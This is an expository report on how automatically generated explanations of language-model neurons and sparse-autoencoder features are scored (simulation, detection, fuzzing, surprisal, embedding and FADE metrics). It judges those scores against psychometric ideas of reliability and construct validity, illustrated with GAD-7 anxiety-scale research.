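# Validating Automatically Generated Neuron Explanations with Measurement Theory

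## Neurons, explanations and the terms of measurement theory

A neuron explanation is a short description, in ordinary language, of the inputs that activate one small component of a neural network. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write these explanations in bulk and to grade each one with a single number. Deciding whether to trust that number is a measurement problem, which psychologists have studied for most of a century in exams and questionnaires. Their terms apply to neuron explanations with little change.

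### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that represent a token in that layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and runs the sum through a simple function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation on that token. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a given neuron will respond to. To find out, a researcher runs a lot of text through the model and looks for what the high-activation tokens have in common. If a neuron's activation were 8.1 on "Tuesday", 7.6 on "Friday" and almost zero elsewhere, "days of the week" would be a sensible first explanation.

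Researchers first explained neurons by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Safety motivates much of the later work, as researchers hope that examining a model's internals will reveal behaviour, especially deception, that tests of its outputs can miss. Explaining a handful of neurons is of little use for that, since nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

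Language models have too many neurons for people to explain them all by hand. GPT-2, a small model even in 2023, has 307,200, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 25 working years. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the task to GPT-4, and OpenAI released the resulting explanations for all of GPT-2's neurons. One model, the explainer, writes an explanation of a neuron. A second, the grader, predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score reflects how well the predictions match the actual activations.

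Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, so a short phrase describes them poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. The study also treated each explanation as a claim about what the neuron does inside the model, tested it by intervening on the neuron, and found little or no causal effect. The paper ends by questioning whether neurons are the right level of analysis.

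Most researchers who generate explanations automatically have since moved to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained separately from the model under study. It converts the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the original activations from the nonzero ones. Each position in the long list is a feature. The autoencoders in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), for example, mostly keep about 160 features active per token. Because there are many features and only a few can be active at once, each one should ideally represent a single concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the original motivation for sparse autoencoders.

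The move made automation more necessary. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, notes that one autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label. The move also meant explaining features of a second network, trained on the model's activations, instead of neurons in the model itself. Van der Ben and colleagues note from earlier work that autoencoders trained on identical data learn different features when only the random starting point differs. For grading, though, neurons and features are alike, because each gives one number per token and an explanation of either is a claim about when that number is high.

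### A questionnaire for anxiety

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety directly, so they ask people about it. The GAD-7, a widely used questionnaire for generalised anxiety, has seven items, including one about worrying too much. Respondents rate each item from 0 (not at all) to 3 (almost every day), and the ratings add up to a score between 0 and 21. This score is distinct from the construct, which is the anxiety itself, and the rest of this report depends on that distinction. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

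Classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment of the subject, splits the score in two:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get if they retook the questionnaire endlessly, each time with no memory of earlier attempts. Error is the difference between today's result and that average, caused by things like a bad night or a misread question. Someone whose average is 9 and who scores 11 today has an error of +2. The true score includes everything that stays constant across retakings, such as a habit of avoiding extreme answers on any questionnaire. It is therefore not the same as the person's real level of anxiety, although the name leads many newcomers to think so.

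Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. Error, by assumption, has nothing to do with the true score, so the two variances simply add:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

With a true-score variance of 16 and an error variance of 4, reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate reliability indirectly. One way is to test the same people twice. According to the summary in *Savouring as an Intervention to Decrease Negative Affect in Anxious Mothers*, GAD-7 scores from two sittings agreed at 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another way is to check how consistently the items move together. Kliem, Sachser and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,519 people in Germany in *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the GAD-7* and got 0.90 on the usual index,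 Cronbach's alpha.

A good test can have low retest reliability if what it measures changes. Anxiety rises and falls, for example, and an anxiety scale should register a successful course of therapy. Cronbach and Meehl therefore hold that whether stability counts for or against a test depends on the theory of the construct. This reasoning applies less to a trained network, because its weights do not change between two gradings. If the same explanation gets a different grade on the same sort of text, the cause lies somewhere in the grading procedure.

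### From reliability to validity

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so it should also be compared with a better measure. The GAD-7 was compared with psychiatrists' diagnostic interviews. In the original validation that Kliem and colleagues cite, 89% of people with the disorder scored 10 or more, and 82% of those without it scored below 10. But a diagnostic interview also relies on judgement. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid" partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That rating may be no better a sample of rigidity than the test it is meant to check. Human ratings of neuron explanations are also judgements, and they too may be no better than the measures they are used to check.

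They propose construct validity for cases where no single criterion is good enough. It is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of its construct, and the evidence has to come from several directions. In their example, an invented test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweaty palms, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, since it might measure academic ambition instead. In further invented results, the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results make ambition look like a poor interpretation. They call the set of laws that connects a construct to other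 constructs and to observations a nomological network, and argue that a construct gets its meaning from its place in that network.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) named the two sides of this evidence convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity means that a score does not rise with things it is not meant to measure. They require both, because a test can be invalid if it correlates too highly with tests of other constructs. They argue that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. In data on schoolchildren that they reanalyse, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, while classmates' ratings of courtesy correlate at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The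 first figure mostly reflects how children rate one another. To separate the effects of trait and method, they tabulate the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods.

They also put reliability and validity on one scale, defining reliability as agreement between two very similar methods and validity as agreement between two very different ones. By that standard, if two language models grade the same explanation from nearly the same prompt and agree, their agreement is close to reliability and is little evidence of validity.

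The anxiety scales show how hard it can be to establish discriminant validity, even for a test that does well on reliability. In *Psychometric Properties of the General Anxiety Disorder 7-Item (GAD-7) Scale*, psychiatric patients' GAD-7 scores correlated 0.69 and 0.76 with two other anxiety scales, and 0.69, 0.64 and 0.58 with three depression scales. The correlations with anxiety are higher overall, as they should be, but only slightly. In the German sample, the items correlated more strongly with a depression questionnaire than with the anxiety part of another inventory. Anxious people are often depressed as well, which accounts for some of this. Kliem and colleagues suspect that method variance accounts for some of the rest, since the depression questionnaire uses the same 0-to-3 answer scale as the GAD-7.

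*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* cites a meta-analysis of the most cited scale for trait anxiety. The scale's retest reliability averages 0.88, but its scores correlate about as strongly with measures of depression (0.61 on average) as with measures of anxiety (0.59). The meta-analysis recommends reading the scores as general negative feeling, so a reliable scale was mislabelled for decades.

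Correlations of this kind can sometimes bound how much of a score reflects its construct. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, at least 16% of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, perhaps 36% or more is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%, though the lower bound is tentative because some of the variance shared with the laboratory task may be unrelated to creativity.

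### What "valid" means

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, concludes that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself. The same neuron score could be good enough for comparing two autoencoders on average but useless for certifying that a particular feature detects deception. Messick divides threats to validity into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation means that the test is too narrow, like an anxiety scale that asks about worry but not sleep. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, as when slow readers score lower on a test of subject knowledge. Messick also allows scores to describe objects as well as people, so his account is not limited to human test-takers.

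Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, think this whole tradition is mistaken. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, patterns of correlation with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores.

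Philosophers have recently taken up the same dispute about language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl, arguing that nobody can yet show that a model has "reasoning" as an internal attribute that causes its test results. Borsboom's objection to their account is that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to fix their meaning. Freiesleben replies that this is less of a problem for language models, because it is easier to run many more tests on a model than on a person.

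Neuron explanations are in part an easier case than reasoning, because a neuron certainly exists and anyone with the model's weights can compute its activation on any text. But the attribute being measured is how well a given sentence describes the neuron, which depends on how a reader interprets the sentence (does "days of the week" cover "Mon"?) and on which texts count. Once researchers settle both, Borsboom's first condition looks fairly safe, and the main concern is the second, whether the explanation's accuracy drives the score. An experimenter can test this by replacing a good explanation with a bad one and checking whether the score falls. Cronbach and Meehl also rated experimental intervention above simple retesting, so the two camps want much of the same evidence here, even if they disagree about what it proves.

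Cronbach and Meehl describe a test that closely resembles neuron grading. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several traits of the judge that affected how he saw everybody, so they were not evidence that he had understood this particular person well. A grading model that predicts activations from an explanation could have the same problem.

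The table below shows how the terms correspond. Only the match for "rater" is rough, because people who take the GAD-7 rate themselves. The closest equivalent is the clinician in a diagnostic interview.

| Term | Anxiety | Neuron explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | The respondent | A unit together with its explanation |
| Item | One question | One text, or one token in it, that the grader judges |
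| Rater | The interviewing clinician | The grader, a language model or a person |
| Score | The sum from 0 to 21 | A number for how well the grader's predictions or judgements match the unit's real activations |
| Construct | Anxiety | How well the explanation describes the unit |

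## How simulation scoring works

In May 2023 OpenAI published the scoring method on which most later ones are based. The models it used, GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL, are obsolete, and so are the results, but researchers still use the basic procedure, and later scores are easiest to understand as changes to it.

### Writing an explanation

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI collected the data. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training text through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, it then found the excerpts with the highest activation on any single token and gave five of them to GPT-4.

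Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report slightly different numbers (50,000 texts and the top 20). The 20 and the five are probably compatible, because *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version of the protocol in which the researcher collects 20 top texts, shows the explainer five of them and keeps another five for grading.

GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside it. Activations were rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The prompt also included a few examples of other neurons' activations paired with good explanations. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase explaining the new neuron. OpenAI used top-activating excerpts because, as Atkinson and Feucht report, they led to better explanations than random ones.

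Lee and colleagues point out that the list format takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for a person to follow. Their best replacement, also one of the simplest, was the plain excerpt followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it also raised the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the format made no significant difference, so the gain seems to come from giving a weaker model a less cluttered prompt.

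### Predicting the activations

Grading begins with the simulator, which was also GPT-4 in OpenAI's study. It receives the explanation and a new text without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation for each token, again on a scale from 0 to 10.

The obvious way to do this is to send one request per token, which is slow. OpenAI's faster version, all-at-once simulation, uses a single prompt that lists every token in the text with the word "unknown" where its activation should be. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token at every position in its prompt. So at each "unknown" the researcher can look up the probabilities of the numbers 0 to 10, discard everything else, rescale the remainder to add up to 1, and take the average:

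predicted activation = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

If the simulator assigned a probability of 0.6 to an activation of 0, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 9, the predicted activation would be the expected value, (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.1 × 9) = 3.3. This prediction is low to moderate, even though all the probability is on the neuron being either silent or strongly active.

This trick requires access to the probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues had to use a version of GPT-3.5 as their simulator, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* uses GPT-3.5 for the same reason. The term "simulation score" has therefore covered results from different simulator models almost from the start.

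The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of grader. The usual sample is ten texts the explainer has not seen: five from the neuron's top texts and five drawn at random. The top texts are needed because most units are inactive most of the time, so random texts alone would often contain no activations to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Five random texts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, and about 97% of the time none of them would activate such a feature.

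*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) adds a statistical reason for including top texts. A few very large activations account for much of a feature's variation, and a small random sample will usually miss them and so underestimate the true correlation. The mixed sample overestimates it, because top texts are fairly easy to tell from random ones. The paper found significantly lower scores on random texts alone than on the mixture, as OpenAI had earlier.

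### The correlation, worked by hand

The score is the Pearson correlation between the real and the predicted activations. The researcher pools the tokens from all ten texts, which gives 640 pairs of numbers, and calculates

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens. The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

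Suppose a neuron responds to the names of weekdays. In a text of eight tokens, it is equally active on "Tuesday" and "Friday" and inactive on the rest. Given the explanation "references to particular days", the simulator predicts activity on "tomorrow" as well.

| | See | you | Tuesday | or | Friday | , | not | tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
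| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The real activations average 2.5 and the predicted ones 3.75. On each weekday, the real value is 7.5 above its average and the prediction is 6.25 above its own, so the two weekdays add 2 × 46.875 = 93.75 to the numerator. On "tomorrow", the real value is 2.5 below average while the prediction is 6.25 above, which subtracts 15.625. On the other five tokens, both values are below average, which adds 5 × 9.375 = 46.875 and brings the numerator to 125. The squared deviations add up to 150 for the real activations and 187.5 for the predicted ones, and the square root of their product is 167.7. So r = 125 / 167.7 = 0.745.

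An explanation can also be too narrow. If it had been "the word Tuesday", the simulator would have missed "Friday", and the same calculation would give 0.65. One miss lowers the score more here than one false alarm. A simple count of correct tokens would not show this difference, because the simulator gets seven of the eight tokens right in both cases. Such a count would also give a high score to a simulator that always predicted no activation, which would be right 97% of the time in a 64-token text with two active tokens.

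*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 such measures with two basic checks, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test, which concern much the same two errors as the weekday example. Most measures in common use failed at least one test, but Pearson correlation was among the five that passed both.

Because correlation ignores scale, the score would still be 0.745 if the simulator had predicted 4 instead of 10 on all three tokens. The size of the predictions does matter for some purposes, such as when researchers replace the neuron's real activations in the network with the predicted ones. Researchers then need a calibration step to convert the simulator's arbitrary 0-to-10 scale into the neuron's own units.

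In the weekday example, a straight-line calibration would turn each predicted 10 into 6.67, the average real activation on those three tokens, and leave each 0 at 0. The calibrated predictions account for 56% of the variance in the real activations. When the line is the best fit to the same tokens, this share is always the square of the correlation, here 0.745. Calibration doesn't change the correlation, so a score can be squared to find the share of variance that calibrated predictions would explain on the sampled texts. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, and 0.35 to 12%.

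### What OpenAI found in 2023

Most of the 307,200 explanations scored badly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an average score of 0.151 from OpenAI's study, equivalent to explaining about 2% of the variance, and notes that scores close to 0 were the most common in most layers. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, with scores of at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and treated any score above 0.35 as a sign that a neuron was interpretable. The high error rates in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* come from the top 0.6% of neurons, where the method performs best.

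OpenAI reported that more capable explainers produced higher scores. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised the explanation based on the neuron's activations on them, and when the subject model was trained with a different activation function (the simple function at the end of each neuron's calculation). Scores were lower for larger subject models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

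One experiment suggested that neurons themselves were part of the problem. Atkinson and Feucht describe how OpenAI searched layer 10 for better-explained directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. OpenAI repeatedly generated an explanation for a direction, then adjusted the weights to raise the correlation between the direction's activations and the simulator's predictions. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that increase is expected because the search optimised the same score used to evaluate it. Still, the gap is large, and it fits with the later move from neurons to sparse autoencoder features.

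OpenAI had contractors write and evaluate explanations, and concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worse than the contractors', though its public summary gives no figure for the gap. Larger models were better at simulating neurons, but according to Atkinson and Feucht, none, including GPT-4, had reached human performance. A low score in 2023 could therefore mean that the neuron had no simple description, that the explanation of a simple neuron was poor, or that the simulator used a good explanation badly, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

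OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. Besides the polysemantic neurons, some neurons may respond to a single thing that people have no word for. The explanations also describe only what activates a neuron, not what its activation does. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and "full stops" would score equally well either way. Since a score reflects a correlation on one sample of text, an explanation with a high score could still fail on unfamiliar text. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones, and that the method was far from detecting anything like dishonesty.

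### Easier questions for the grader

Sparse autoencoders have millions of features, so simulating them all takes a great deal of compute. The case for predicting exact activations is also weaker, because each feature is zero on nearly every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* argues that a crude predictor that only separates "active" from "silent" could capture most of a feature's variance. The paper therefore treats an explanation as a classifier that should help a grader tell the texts that activate a feature from those that do not. It proposes four scores based on this idea, and a fifth that scores interventions on the feature.

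In detection, the grader reads the explanation and several whole texts, then picks out the texts that should activate the feature. EleutherAI described an early set-up in July 2024. For each feature, it drew 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts that did not activate the feature. It presented them in mixed batches of five. It reported balanced accuracy, the average of the grader's accuracy on the activating texts and its accuracy on the rest. A grader that gives the same answer every time scores 0.5, whatever the proportion of activating texts.

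Fuzzing works at the level of tokens. Every text in the 2024 set-up activated the feature, but brackets marked the active tokens in 50 texts and randomly chosen inactive tokens in another 20. The grader had to identify which texts were marked correctly. This resembles simulation more closely, since simulating a feature is mostly a matter of deciding which tokens are active.

The two tasks catch different mistakes. EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A grader given the explanation "the word stop" could do well at fuzzing, because the active token in these texts is always "stop". Detection could expose the missing condition, but only if one of the texts that don't activate the feature contained "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, and a random sample of 20 seldom would. EleutherAI concedes that random counterexamples are a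 weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. It makes the same criticism of simulation, where marking every "stop" can still produce a high correlation.

When EleutherAI looked at individual features in this early version of fuzzing, it also found that the grader, Llama 3 70B, failed badly on the wrongly marked texts. It suspected that the task was too hard. Detection is easier because the grader does not have to locate the feature within the text.

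Surprisal scoring involves no question to the grader. It relies on a language model's basic ability to assign a probability to a text, and compares that probability under two conditions:

information value = log p(text | explanation) − log p(text | fixed dummy explanation)

The explanation "cooking instructions" should make a recipe more probable when placed before it, but not a football report. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text has a higher information value than a randomly chosen non-activating one. This is the AUROC, and a score of 0.5 is chance. The paper says its version of surprisal scoring needs improvement.

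Embedding scoring takes even less compute. It converts the explanation and each text separately with a small encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The more similar a text's numbers are to the explanation's, the more likely the method rates it to be an activating text. The score is again an AUROC. The encoder had 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not do significantly better.

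The table gives the paper's cost estimates for scoring each feature on 100 texts, based on prices at the time. The grader is Llama 70B for every method except embedding.

| Score | What the grader has to produce | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | A number from 0 to 10, in a separate request for each token | $18,700 |
| Simulation, all at once | Probabilities of 0 to 10 at every token | $3,600 |
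| Fuzzing | A yes or no on the marks in each text | $676 |
| Detection | A yes or no on each whole text | $588 |
| Surprisal | The probability of each text, with and without the explanation | No figure, but less than simulation |
| Embedding | A list of numbers for each text and for the explanation | $50 |

The cost gap between simulation and detection was wider with a leading closed model as the grader. All-at-once simulation needs the probabilities at each position in the prompt, which the providers of these models do not release, so a researcher using Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had to simulate one token at a time. That would have cost about $219,000 per 100,000 features, compared with $5,500 for detection.

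These figures slightly favor the newer scores, because hardly anyone ran simulation on 100 texts per feature. On the usual ten texts, all-at-once simulation with Llama would cost about $360, less than detection on 100. For similar money, detection or fuzzing lets a researcher test a much larger sample, including texts from the lower end of the activation range, which top-and-random sampling largely skips. In the 2025 experiments, each feature had 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones.

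### A simulator trained for the job

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research laboratory, released explanations for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept simulation but made the simulator more efficient. A general-purpose model needs a long prompt with worked examples before it can simulate a neuron, so they fine-tuned, or further trained, a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama to take an explanation and a text and directly output a number from 0 to 10 for each token.

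The simulator's training data came from real neurons and consisted of about 105,000 texts paired with explanations that GPT-4o-mini had written. Some of these explanations were bad, and a simulator trained on bad explanations learns to predict activations from the wrong words. Choi and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. They used the first simulator to find the best explanation for each neuron in a new set, then trained a second simulator on those explanations.

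They also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, to produce the kind of explanation that had scored best. For each neuron, they generated 25 candidates and kept the one with the highest score. They did this twice, once for positive activations and once for negative ones, because Llama's neurons can have strong activations of either sign. The full process cost $0.046 per neuron. Only about a cent of that was for simulation, even though the simulator scored 50 candidates.

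The resulting explanations averaged 0.61 on separate test texts, compared with 0.55 for explanations written by a person. Choi and colleagues had four people try the task, and the one with consistently higher scores, an author of the study, then explained 100 randomly chosen neurons. This person could see the simulator's score and revise, and wrote about three versions per neuron.

The comparison may have favoured the automatic explanations, since the simulator had been trained on similar ones. Choi and colleagues repeated it with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, using OpenAI's prompting method. The automatic explanations still scored higher, 0.38 against 0.34, but the gap was smaller. The drop in both averages is more striking than the gap between them. Changing the simulator removed more than a third of the score, even though the explanations, neurons and texts stayed the same.

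Transluce's score of 0.61 therefore doesn't show that its explanations are four times as good as OpenAI's, which scored 0.151. The two used different subject models and different simulators. Transluce also picked the best of many candidate explanations and scored them on 20 top texts and five random ones, whereas the usual sample is half random. Choi and colleagues emphasise comparisons within their own set-up, not absolute scores. They also warn that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between explanations and activations that no person would recognise, and then reward explanations that are less useful to people.

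### What researchers use in 2026

The two-stage design has remained in use longer than the models it began with. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still calls it the standard pipeline, but criticises an existing grading method based on the yes-or-no question of whether a feature was active. If the validation texts are a purely random sample, a rare feature may be inactive on all of them, leaving its explanation untested.

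OpenAI's explanation prompt is also still in use on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations. The site's *oai_token-act-pair* is the original list of tokens and activations, adapted to newer models. A revision from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also gives the explainer the output words that the unit promotes and instructs it to leave out filler such as "phrases related to". Both prompts generate explanations, so their continued use is little evidence of how people now score them.

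EleutherAI maintains an open-source scoring library, delphi, which grew out of its work on detection and fuzzing. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) added two scores to delphi that don't require an explanation. In one, intruder detection, the grader sees several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and must find the odd one out. A high score means the feature's texts have something recognisable in common, whether or not anyone has described it correctly.

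## What a high score is supposed to mean

A feature can score high on intruder detection and low on simulation, and both scores can be correct, because only simulation depends on what the explanation says. Both tests are said to measure interpretability, a word that covers at least four different properties.

### Four properties behind one word

A high score can mean that the explanation is accurate about inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines a good explanation as a human-understandable approximation of the function from an input to the unit's activation. Such an explanation has to separate the inputs that activate the unit strongly from those that don't. OpenAI claimed less, taking a score of 0.8 or more to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. An explanation could meet that standard and still be wrong about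 weaker activations, or about texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron.

A unit's interpretability, or whether it responds to a single coherent concept, is separate from the accuracy of its description. In *FADE*, a framework for evaluating feature descriptions, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out that a feature can respond to several unrelated topics and still have an accurate description, as long as the description covers them all. For example, "Mentions of Socrates or of Los Angeles" might perfectly describe a polysemantic feature. A feature with one clear concept can also have a bad description.

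A high score may also be meant to reflect the quality of a whole dictionary, the full set of features that a sparse autoencoder learns. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* lists five requirements for a dictionary. Each feature should stand for one concept, no two features should duplicate each other, the set should cover all the concepts in the layer, no feature should be permanently inactive, and only a few should be active on any input. An average of explanation scores relates only to the first requirement, so ten copies of one well-explained feature would average as high as ten different features that are equally well explained.

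Such an average also counts every feature equally, although a few features account for much more of the activation than others. In the median autoencoder that the paper examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. To see whether this matters, Zhang and Wang, who wrote the paper, sampled over 28,000 features from more than 600 autoencoders. A language model used each explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate the feature. It got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, and 64.1% for the rest (guessing would give 17%). The gap is small, and it was not statistically significant for two of the seven autoencoder designs. Duplication was a more serious problem. Features in the top quarter typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates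 as the average active feature.

The last thing an explanation might describe is the unit's role in the model's behaviour. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. Its effect on the output is much clearer, since it makes words like "she", "her" and "herself" more likely. "Promotes gendered pronouns" is a good explanation of that feature, but a simulator could use it to predict activations only by working out where the subject model was about to produce such a pronoun. A correct explanation of what a unit does can therefore get a low score.

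An accurate explanation of a feature's inputs can still mislead about its effect on the model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang found two features in one autoencoder that were rarely active on the same token. One was active on definite articles and the other on possessive forms such as "whose". But when the researchers added each feature's contribution at points where both were inactive, the model's predictions shifted in almost the same way. Accurate explanations of the two features' inputs would differ, and neither would reveal this shared effect. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* concludes that an ideal account should cover both inputs and outputs, possibly with a separate explanation for each.

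Simulation scores bear directly only on accuracy about inputs. Anyone who cites one as evidence of the other three properties needs a further argument.

### Where a low score comes from

Even as a measure of accuracy, a low score doesn't show whether the explanation, the unit or the simulator is at fault. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work finding that scores fall in later layers and with larger dictionaries, so a difference between two average scores can easily have several causes.

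Puri and colleagues try to separate them by replacing the single number with four:

- *Clarity* is high if texts that a language model writes to fit the description activate the feature more than random texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if natural texts that express the described concept activate the feature more than texts that do not.
- *Purity* is high if the feature's strongest activations fall on the described concept and on little else.
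- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

The pattern across the four scores can suggest what is wrong. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low because invented sentences about belts did not activate the feature. The problem was in the description rather than the feature. Another description captured its feature's main concept but had low purity, which Puri and colleagues attributed to polysemanticity. These readings are not certain, since a third description also had low purity but was merely too broad.

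The four measures still depend on a language model as rater. Puri and colleagues had several models rate texts against the same descriptions of the same features, with GPT-4o as the reference. On texts that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept, a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the same rating 92.6% of the time, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama did so 20.9% of the time. A researcher who wants to know why a score is low similarly has to vary the feature, the description or the rater while holding the other two fixed.

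High scores are ambiguous too. Puri and colleagues took 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with Transluce's explanations of them, and compared the top tenth by simulation score to the whole sample. The top tenth was only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and it was worse on purity. They suspect that training Transluce's explainer on explanations with high simulation scores led it to neglect the other qualities.

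### An explanation as a set of strings

To test whether an explanation is accurate, an experimenter must first decide what it means. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, treats an explanation as a set of strings, or pieces of text. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for the set that contains "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "the year before 2002" and infinitely many others. The explanation is accurate if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no string outside it. An infinite set can't be tested in full, so the experimenter picks a finite sample of its strings, along with some from outside it, such as "pizza".

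The claim can fail in two ways. In a Type I error, a string fits the explanation but the neuron stays inactive. In a Type II error, a string activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation. Two familiar statistics summarise them:

precision = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all fitting strings

recall = activating strings that fit the explanation / all activating strings

F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are.

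Huang and colleagues applied this to 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from about 1,700 whose GPT-4 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the mistakes and ambiguous cases.

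Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. On average, about a third of the strings covered by a neuron's explanation did not activate it, and half of the strings that did activate it were outside the explanation. One neuron, explained as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, explained as responding to colour words, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations carried some information. But within this high-scoring group, a higher simulation score was not associated with a higher F1 (correlation −0.1).

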